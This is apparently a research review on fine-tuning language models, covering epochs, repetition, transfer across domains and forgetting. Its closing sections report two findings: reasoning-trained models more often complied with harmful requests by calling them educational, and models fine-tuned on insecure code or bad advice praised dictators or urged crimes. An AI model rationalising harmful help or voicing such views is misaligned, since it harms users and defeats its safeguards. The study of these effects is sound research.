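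Qwen3-4B's decline may not come from repetition alone. With the number of steps fixed, more epochs mean fewer examples, and at 128 epochs only 400 remained. The learning rate may also have been too high for 128 passes over the same texts, because the researchers tuned it for each model on the one-epoch run. That tuning should favour the one-epoch models, so it cannot explain the advantage of repetition.

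Their results on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B can be used to separate the effects of the two changes. For each of four starting settings for Olmo3-7B, the table shows how average accuracy changed with four times as many epochs or four times as many examples. Both changes add the same number of training steps.

| Starting point | Accuracy | Four times the epochs | Four times the examples |
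|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 examples, 1 epoch | 10.6% | 24.1% | 13.3% |
| 3,200 examples, 2 epochs | 17.3% | 33.3% | 18.5% |
| 1,600 examples, 4 epochs | 22.1% | 35.5% | 24.1% |
| 800 examples, 8 epochs | 25.4% | 30.1% | 33.3% |

When a model had made up to four passes over its examples, more passes helped far more than new data. After eight passes, new data helped slightly more. The quality of the new data also mattered. When the solutions came from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, using four times as many examples never raised accuracy by more than 1.6 points.

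Other researchers also found that moderate repetition helps. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) report in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that eight epochs on 2,500 examples beat one epoch on 20,000.

### Unfinished answers

Much of the improvement in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment came from the model learning to finish its answers, which is a simpler skill than reasoning. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch and 89% after 32 epochs, and unfinished answers counted as wrong.

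For GPQA, the researchers also give the accuracy among finished answers.

| Epochs | Examples | Answers finished | Correct, out of all | Correct, out of those finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

When the one-epoch model finished an answer, it was right about as often as the 16-epoch model, so repetition seems mainly to have taught the model to finish its reasoning. But the one-epoch model probably finished the easier questions, which makes the comparison not quite fair. Its overall score would have been 31% if it had guessed on all the questions it didn't finish, and 43% if it had done as well on them as on those it did. The 16-epoch model scored 40%, so its reasoning may have improved by up to about 9 points or not at all. Forcing every model to answer before the limit would help to settle this.

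Held-out loss is poorly suited to detecting this kind of improvement, because the marker that ends an answer is one token among thousands and hardly affects the average.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model learned the form of a solution more than its content. They trained one copy of Olmo3-7B on solutions with right final answers and another on solutions with wrong ones, each for 16 epochs. The model trained on wrong solutions did better on GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%) and AIME 2024 (40.0% against 37.3%) and slightly worse on AIME 2025. Kopiczko and colleagues say another possible explanation is that wrong solutions tend to come from harder problems, which may be useful practice in themselves.

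Repetition did not increase forgetting as they measured it. For the same number of steps, many epochs on 200 examples lowered the MMLU score less than one epoch on a larger set did. But they scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. In Shi and colleagues' replay experiments, that kind of test missed most of the damage to longer answers.

### Over-memorisation

Ruan and colleagues looked for harm that a stable test score might hide. They use the term over-memorisation for a model that has memorised its training data and assigns low probability to reference solutions, yet keeps its accuracy on the test set. In their main comparison, they used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a dataset derived from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH, and compared the checkpoints after 3 and 10 epochs.

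| Measure | 3 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K (close to target data) | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy on MATH (close to target data) | 28.9% | 28.5% |
| Average accuracy on six out-of-distribution sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K with a harmless sentence added to the prompt | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Variety of wording (higher means more varied) | 47.7 | 37.7 |

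Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident about a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.2. The perplexity of GSM8K's reference solutions was 4.5 times as high after 10 epochs as after 3, although accuracy had hardly changed.

The largest out-of-distribution fall was on MMLU-STEM, from 17.9% to 12.0%. Its questions have four options, so both scores are below chance, and the models probably often failed to answer in the expected form. Without this test, the average fell by only 1.2 points, from 68.6% to 67.4%. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on questions about tables and rose by 1.8 on Minerva, another mathematics set. These results suggest that the longer training slightly harmed generalisation, but most of the six sets consist of mathematics problems, so they are a fairly mild test of it.

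The loss of variety is better established, as it appeared in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. This matters in practice because developers often let a model try a problem several times and keep the best answer. With three or more attempts per question, the 10-epoch model was less likely than the 3-epoch model to get at least one right. Longer training also made the training data less private. Given one training example and one new example, a simple attack based on the model's loss on each correctly identified the training example 72% of the time after 10 epochs, up from 59% after 3.

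Ruan and colleagues averaged the weights of the two checkpoints, which takes little compute, and the resulting model beat both, scoring 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the six out-of-distribution sets. Giving less weight in the loss to tokens that the model already predicts confidently also helped, and the out-of-distribution average was then 60.9% after 10 epochs.

### Where the two studies conflict

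These results seem to contradict those of Kopiczko and colleagues because the two studies compared different things. Ruan and colleagues kept the same 100,000 examples and trained for longer, starting from a 3-epoch model that already did the task well. Kopiczko and colleagues used fewer distinct examples as they added epochs, and their one-epoch model could rarely finish an answer. A model can gain 20 points by learning to finish its answers and still become overconfident. Kopiczko and colleagues did not measure calibration, but they found that the model's predictions on held-out solutions became more confident with more epochs.

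The two papers disagree on how long to train. Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four epochs, but in Kopiczko and colleagues' setting, Olmo3-7B scored 11 points lower after four epochs than after 16. Solution length probably explains much of this difference, since a model has more to learn about organising and ending a long chain of reasoning than a short calculation.

The evidence on variety is mixed. Kopiczko and colleagues measured how often a model solved a problem at least once in several attempts. For Olmo3-7B, this rate rose from 40% at one epoch to 69% at 16, partly because the model finished more of its answers, and was 72% at 128. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 71% at 16 epochs to 62% at 32, while the model's average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. This pattern resembles the narrowing that Ruan and colleagues found, although the 32-epoch run also used half as many examples.

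### Hyperfitting

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already found a benefit from much more extreme overfitting. They fine-tuned models on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, for 20 epochs at a very low learning rate. The training loss fell almost to zero, and the held-out loss got much worse.

They then had the models continue texts using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token and usually makes a language model repeat itself. Human judges compared each continuation with the original author's. The last two columns give the share of continuations that the judges rated at least as good as the original.

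| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rated as good or better, before | Rated as good or better, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 245 | 467 | 4.9% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 389 | 25.6% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29 | 255 | 34.4% | 52.4% |

Fewer than 2% of the continuations shared more than ten tokens in a row with the training passages, so the models were not simply copying memorised text. The improvement also extended beyond the target data. Llama 3.1 8B, trained only on fiction, improved from 21.9% to 41.0% on fiction, from 26.0% to 40.4% on Wikipedia and from 24.8% to 40.8% on news. Its pretraining data probably included text like Wikipedia and news, so the test does not show transfer to a kind of text that was new to the model.

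Greedy decoding makes the benefit look larger than it would be in normal use. Most applications pick each token partly at random, which already reduces repetition. When sampled this way, the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.5%, only about 4 points below the hyperfitted model.

In another test with TinyLlama, Carlsson and colleagues reduced the number of training passages but kept the number of training steps at 5,000. The fine-tuned model's text remained much less repetitive than the original model's until only eight passages were left. They measured repetition by the share of distinct tokens in a text, which is a crude guide to quality.

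Hyperfitted models put almost all the probability on one token. Lowering the temperature setting similarly sharpens the probabilities, without changing their order. Sharper probabilities alone cannot explain the better greedy text, because greedy decoding always takes the top token. *Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that hyperfitting changes which tokens rank highest, depending on the context, and that most of this change happens in the last layer. Sharper probabilities alone would not have produced the eighth right answer in the ten-question example either.

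### What to measure and when to stop

Early stopping on held-out loss often ends training too soon. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) covers models fine-tuned as agents that answer questions in several steps. In 10 of 11 runs of the baseline method, the held-out loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the most accurate checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. Stopping at the lowest loss would have reduced accuracy on held-out questions by 2.1 to 6.7 points.

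The drop in accuracy was smaller in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which covers 60 runs on small sets of mathematics problems. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on about 300 held-out examples lowered accuracy on new problems by 0.7 points compared with keeping the last one. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers did better than choosing by loss, but no better than keeping the last checkpoint (the difference was 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35). In a run of sensible length, a developer may gain little by choosing a checkpoint instead of keeping the last one.

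All of these comparisons used data similar to the target data. Ruan and colleagues also tested on out-of-distribution data, comparing checkpoints chosen by lowest loss with those chosen by highest validation accuracy. With LoRA, the lowest loss came at epoch 2 and the highest validation accuracy at epoch 9. The checkpoint chosen by loss scored 1.3 points lower than the one chosen by accuracy on data close to the target, but 2.7 points higher on the out-of-distribution sets. With PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, choosing by loss lowered the score by 3 points on data close to the target and brought no gain on the out-of-distribution sets. For both methods, the checkpoint after the first epoch did best on the out-of-distribution sets, but neither rule picked it.

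The held-out loss is still useful for some comparisons. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that, among fine-tuned models with the same base model, dataset and fine-tuning method, those with a lower held-out loss also tend to give answers that a judge rates higher. This held in 14 of 16 groups of runs. The loss may be a better guide to quality there because the runs differed mainly in how well they had learned the task, whereas later checkpoints of one run also differ in how confident they have become.

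A rising loss can also be a sign of problems in later training. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics with different numbers of examples and epochs, then trained each with reinforcement learning. Eight epochs gave a better score than two after fine-tuning but a worse one after reinforcement learning. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy after fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the final result, compared with 0.94 for a prediction based on held-out loss and 0.95 for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a checkpoint from epoch 16 scored higher than one from epoch 8, but its performance collapsed during reinforcement learning. The performance of a checkpoint from epoch 1 also collapsed, so too little fine-tuning can be as harmful as too much.

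Repeating a small dataset can make a model lose more of what it learned when it is later fine-tuned on unrelated data. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, one model trained about eight times on each of 579 solutions, and another trained once on each of 4,480. Both then solved about 95% of held-out mathematics problems. After continuing to train each model's LoRA matrices for one epoch on everyday instructions, the model that had repeated its solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other stayed at 94.8%. A third model had trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution each time, and it stayed at 95.0%. The loss therefore came from repeating the same texts rather than from having few problems. Merging the LoRA matrices into the model and training new ones prevented the loss in this test.

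The best number of epochs therefore depends on the data and on what will happen to the model afterwards. For long reasoning solutions, Kopiczko and colleagues' results suggest that 8 to 16 epochs is a reasonable range to try, counting unfinished answers separately at each setting. Fewer epochs are safer for short solutions or for a model that will be trained again. If a stronger model or the model itself can write several correct solutions to each problem, a developer can train on the same problems many times without repeating the same text.

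## Training on one reasoning domain and testing on others

Researchers disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in one domain, such as mathematics, can also make a model better at others, such as programming or science. Some argue that SFT, which usually trains a model on answers it did not write, mostly teaches it to reproduce those answers, while reinforcement learning teaches skills that carry over to new tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

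The dispute mixes two questions: whether fine-tuning on one task gives a model new abilities on other tasks, and whether the model keeps the abilities it already had. A method can achieve either result without the other.

### A rule that changes at test time

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues made the best-known case against supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a navigation task, then tested it with a rule changed in each.

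In the card game, the model must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the unseen test. In the navigation task, the model follows a route through city streets. It answered with compass directions such as "northeast" in training and had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and of single navigation steps that were correct under the changed rules.

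| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The model had a round of SFT before reinforcement learning to stabilise the format of its answers, so the reinforcement learning results reflect both methods. The gains in the card game were also small, at 3 to 3.5 points.

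The navigation score of 1.3% is much lower than a model would get by picking relative directions at random. The model was probably still answering with compass directions, rather than having lost all ability to reason about direction.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (October 2025), using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their target data consisted of only 10,000 card games and 3,981 Sokoban moves, and the training answers contained no reasoning.

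After training with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none when the prompt required numbers instead. When the researchers gave it prompts that required numbers but scored its answers by the original words, it solved 93%. The model could still play, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

The researchers tried two changes to the training data. The first varied the prompts by using four random words as the names of the moves in each Sokoban example and several different values for the face cards. The second added worked reasoning to the answers. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

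| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, moves as numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, as trained | Cards, face cards worth 7 | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 25 | 6 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 70 | 7 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
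| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 87 | 80 |

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed moves but hardly helped in the last column, which uses Chu and colleagues' test rule. That rule changes the instructions and introduces numbers above 10, so the model has to do unfamiliar arithmetic. Worked reasoning raised the score there from 6% to 86%. On this test, the missing reasoning mattered far more than the unchanging prompts to which Lin and colleagues attribute much of SFT's failure.

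Their results show that SFT can generalise to changed rules, but are weaker evidence that it matches reinforcement learning. The SFT models learned from worked reasoning generated by Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. For every method, the researchers also chose the checkpoint with the best average over a group of tests that included the changed rules, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. Some of the reinforcement learning runs were poor even on the target task. The Llama model solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning, compared with 99% after SFT on worked reasoning.

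### From mathematics to code and science

Ren and colleagues tested transfer to other subjects, which are further from the target data than a changed rule is. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with the right final answer. Training lasted eight epochs, or 640 steps.

The solutions had at most 16,384 tokens each, so the dataset contains at most 336 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the text in Olmo 3's first training stage. But 20,480 long, checked solutions are still a large labelled dataset, more than many developers could collect.

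The tests close to the fine-tuning data were MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME 2024. Tests in other areas included LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA (science) and IFEval (following instructions, such as a required format). The fine-tuning data covered none of these areas, but pretraining had surely covered code and science. These tests therefore measure whether training on mathematics helps a model use what it already knows in other areas, not how it handles areas that are new to it.

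The table shows accuracy in per cent during training, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training steps | MATH500 | Code | GPQA | Instructions | Mean length of GPQA answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
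| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

All four scores fell at first and then recovered, a pattern Ren and colleagues call dip and recovery. The mathematics score recovered much sooner than the others. After one epoch, the model had made 73% of its eventual gain on MATH500 but only 20% of its gain on GPQA, and its instruction score was still below where it started. A researcher who stopped there could easily conclude that SFT had taught the model little besides mathematics. Separate runs of only one epoch gave similar results.

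The answer lengths explain part of the dip. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens and averaged 23,300 at step 20, so many probably hit the limit. As in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment, the model had learned to write long reasoning before it learned to finish it. Ren and colleagues also counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Early answers explored many unproductive paths, while later ones were correct more often and used fewer tokens.

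The pattern appeared in other model families too, but the recovery was not always complete. In Granite-4.1-8B, the code score fell from 7.8% to 0.2% and then rose to 43.8%, but the instruction score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3%.

### Repetition and overfitting

Ren and colleagues found that repeating a small part of the dataset beat a single pass over all of it. Both runs took 640 steps with the same batch size.

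| Training data | AIME 2024 | Code | GPQA | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 examples, 8 epochs | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 examples, 1 epoch | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

Repetition helped in other subjects as well as in mathematics. More data still helped somewhat, since eight passes over the full dataset gave 63.3% on GPQA. However, that run used batches eight times as large, so it processed eight times as many examples in the same number of steps.

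They then trained on the full dataset with four schedules to find when training becomes harmful. The default schedule lowers the learning rate from a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁵ to near zero. The table gives the scores at the end of training.

| Schedule | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Code | GPQA | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 epochs, falling rate | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 16 epochs, falling rate | 95.5 | 68.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
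| 16 epochs, constant rate | 94.9 | 64.7 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| 16 epochs, constant rate, twice as high | 90.7 | 37.0 | 30.9 | 49.7 | 49.5 |

Doubling the number of epochs did little harm if the learning rate decreased during training. A constant rate mainly lowered the instruction score, and only the high constant rate caused broad damage. In that run, the code score fell from 51.3% after 320 steps to below the untrained model's 37.5% by the end. MATH500 fell by less than 3 points over the same period, so a developer who watched only that test would have missed most of the damage, although it did show up on the harder AIME problems. The answers also became longer again, which suggests that unusually long answers can be a sign of either too little or too much training.

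### What the training solutions contain

The experiments so far used correct solutions with long reasoning. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on other kinds of data, each time for eight epochs on about 20,000 examples.

| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Code | GPQA | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
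| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| The same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Arithmetic game, long reasoning | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Programming, long reasoning | 95.7 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

Some of the improvement after SFT probably comes from learning to answer questions in the expected form, because the starting model had no instruction training. Training on solutions without the long reasoning helps to estimate that part. These solutions keep the step-by-step summary and answer but leave out the exploration before them. They raised GPQA by 6.5 points, while the full solutions raised it by 21.5, so most of the gain depended on the long reasoning.

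The human solutions came from NuminaMath, a public collection whose solutions are often short and sometimes leave out steps. Training on them cut the code score from 37.5% to 20.4%, and the score recovered little with further training. The MATH500 score also fell slightly, so the loss in coding did not come with a gain in mathematics. Researchers who used only such data could wrongly blame SFT for the effects of poor solutions.

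Familiarity may matter as well as quality. The better solutions came from a model in the same family as the one being trained, so their style may have been more familiar to it and learning them may have required less change. However, InternLM2.5-20B, which is from another family, showed a similar contrast. Its code score stayed near 18% after training on Qwen's short solutions and fell to 3.9% after training on the human ones.

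Training on the arithmetic game, Countdown, gave the clearest evidence that a method of reasoning can transfer. The player combines a few numbers to reach a target, much as in the card game that Chu and colleagues used. The solutions contain almost no mathematical knowledge, but they show how to try an approach, check it and go back after a mistake. Training on them raised the AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%, far more than training on real mathematics solutions without reasoning did. Training on programming instead raised it to 60.3%, so transfer between mathematics and code works in both directions.

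Instruction following got slightly worse after training on the game, and InternLM improved by less than a point on both mathematics tests. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough mathematical knowledge before better search methods can help it.

### Weaker models

They also trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same mathematics solutions. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

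| Model | MATH500 | Code | GPQA | Mean length of GPQA answers after training, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 58.9 → 56.2 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 28,200 |
| 4 billion | 70.8 → 86.2 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 18,800 |
| 8 billion | 76.8 → 90.1 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 14,000 |
| 14 billion | 77.8 → 95.1 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 9,000 |

The smallest model did not improve even on mathematics, so it had little to transfer. Its answers averaged close to the length limit, and one repeated dozens of times a plan to check the same three numbers. The model had copied the appearance of careful reasoning but could not use it. Ren and colleagues describe its gains as marginal or negative on every test, but their detailed results show an increase from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

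To see what the large model had learned better, they compared the probabilities that the largest and smallest models gave to the tokens of 11 long training solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model gave a higher probability to 89% of the tokens. The gap was often largest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a conclusion or a change of approach. The small model had more trouble predicting when to change approach than predicting routine calculations.

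Gains are a poor way to compare these models. The 4-billion-parameter model gained more on GPQA than the 14-billion-parameter one, but it started below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer before fine-tuning.

The source of the solutions also matters. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.1% on code after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems, but 31.0% after training on Qwen's solutions to the same number of problems. A small gain in another subject therefore does not prove that the model is too weak to transfer what it learned.

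### Harmful requests

Training on long reasoning also made the models more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested them on 300 such requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training and 53.7% after training on long mathematics solutions. When it was trained on the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning, it fully complied with 23.3%, so the increase seems to come from the reasoning and not from the mathematics.

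In the examples the researchers examined, the model's responses often mentioned a danger, then described the request as educational and gave harmful details. A search for typical phrases found such self-justification in 67.3% of responses after training with reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training. A response had to contain more than two matching phrases to count, so longer responses had more chances to do so.

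The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse. If so, the habit that helps it with hard mathematics problems also makes it less safe. They did not test this explanation directly.

### New abilities and old ones

Ren and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the same model on the same mathematics problems, with the same number of weight updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. For example, it scored 63.3% on GPQA and 55.1% on code, compared with 51.2% and 44.0% for the better of two reinforcement learning runs. The two methods did about equally well on instruction following.

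This result contradicts the broad claim that SFT only memorises, but it does not show that SFT is generally better at producing transferable skills. The SFT model learned from a stronger model's solutions, while the reinforcement learning model had to find its own. The two methods also used different amounts of computation, and reinforcement learning depends heavily on how the reward is set up.

The evidence favours reinforcement learning more clearly for keeping old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared reinforcement learning with SFT at equal scores on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on six general tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most steeply after training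 on mathematics.

These results look so different partly because the starting models differ. A chat model has already learned to answer questions and follow instructions, so it can forget more than a base model can. Ren and colleagues therefore chose base models to separate new abilities from old ones. Their results do not show how much a finished chat model would forget.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

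Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task move from those of the original model. They measure this distance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(original, fine-tuned), averaged over questions from the target data. A developer can therefore estimate it without any source data.

Two models can be equally accurate but at different distances from the original model. Suppose a model sees a handwritten 4 and has to name any even digit. The original model gives "four" a probability of 0.4, "two" 0.1 and "seven" 0.5, so it is right half the time.

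| Model | "Four" | "Two" | "Seven" | Chance of a correct answer | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, same preference | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned towards "two" | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.19 |

Reinforcement learning tends to produce the result in the middle row. It samples answers that the model already gives and increases the probability of the correct ones, so "four" stays more probable than "two". SFT can produce either result, depending on which correct answer the training data contain.

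The researchers gave a task like this to a small network that had also learned to recognise clothes. They fine-tuned it only on digits and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A curve based on the distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. They also calculated which correct labels would keep the model as close as possible to the original. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so SFT does not have to cause more forgetting if its labels are well chosen.

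In the language models, the distance explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates. Ideal labels are hard to calculate for a real task, since a mathematics problem has a vast number of correct solutions. The distance also measures only forgetting. A model that never changes has a distance of zero and learns nothing, so a short distance does not guarantee good results on unseen data.

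In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) investigated which part of reinforcement learning protects old abilities. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models with up to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown. Models trained with reinforcement learning again forgot less than those trained with SFT. Many versions of reinforcement learning include a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when Llama was trained on instruction following.

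They conclude that the protection against forgetting comes mainly from training on answers that the current model has just written, known as on-policy data. For SFT, collecting correct answers from the original model once was not enough, because the model changes during training and those answers go out of date. Having the model write a new set at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting substantially. This takes much less work than generating new answers at every step, but still requires a way to check which answers are correct.

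## Tests of behaviour unrelated to the fine-tuning data

Ren and colleagues' models complied with more harmful requests after training on mathematics, although the training problems had nothing to do with such requests. Tests of mathematics, code or science would not have revealed this change. To look for such effects, researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow dataset, ask it about topics the dataset doesn't cover, and compare its answers with the original model's. These questions are not entirely new to a chat model, because its earlier training normally covers how to respond to sensitive questions.

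### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw (as described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They then asked the models open questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or called for the enslavement of humans. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

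They also trained models on two control datasets, one of secure code and one in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither produced the effect, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The educational control suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

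A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers selected for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

### Replications

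In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four large models. The table gives the average alignment score on the eight selected questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

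Training on secure code lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points, so comparing the insecure-code model only with the original would exaggerate the effect of the security flaws. None of the four models showed a detectable loss on 228 MMLU questions after training on insecure code. A test that small could miss a drop of two or three points, but with or without such a drop, a developer who relied on it would have seen no sign of the change in behaviour.

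The effect is less common in smaller models trained on code. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code and had each complete 240 sentences. One sentence began with someone being betrayed by a person they trusted. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both random seeds. Three others showed it with one seed and seven with neither.

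Fine-tuning on bad advice affects small models much more. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from one of three fields. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the eight selected questions. This percentage was at most 0.5% for every model after training on good answers from the same fields.

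| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |

The form of the data explains part of the difference. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the same content produced on average 52.5% less misalignment when written as code than as advice. The test questions, which concern harm and safety, are also somewhat more related to bad medical advice than to code.

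The educational control does not always prevent misaligned answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the educational version. The conclusion about intent may therefore hold only for some models.

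### How much depends on the questions and the grader

The gap between 20% and 6% in the original experiment came entirely from the choice of questions. The wording of a question can also matter a great deal. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested variants of the eight selected questions with random tokens added at the end, which hardly changed their meaning. The researchers scored each variant by the average harmfulness of 30 answers on a 100-point scale. Scores for variants of the same question differed by 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model.

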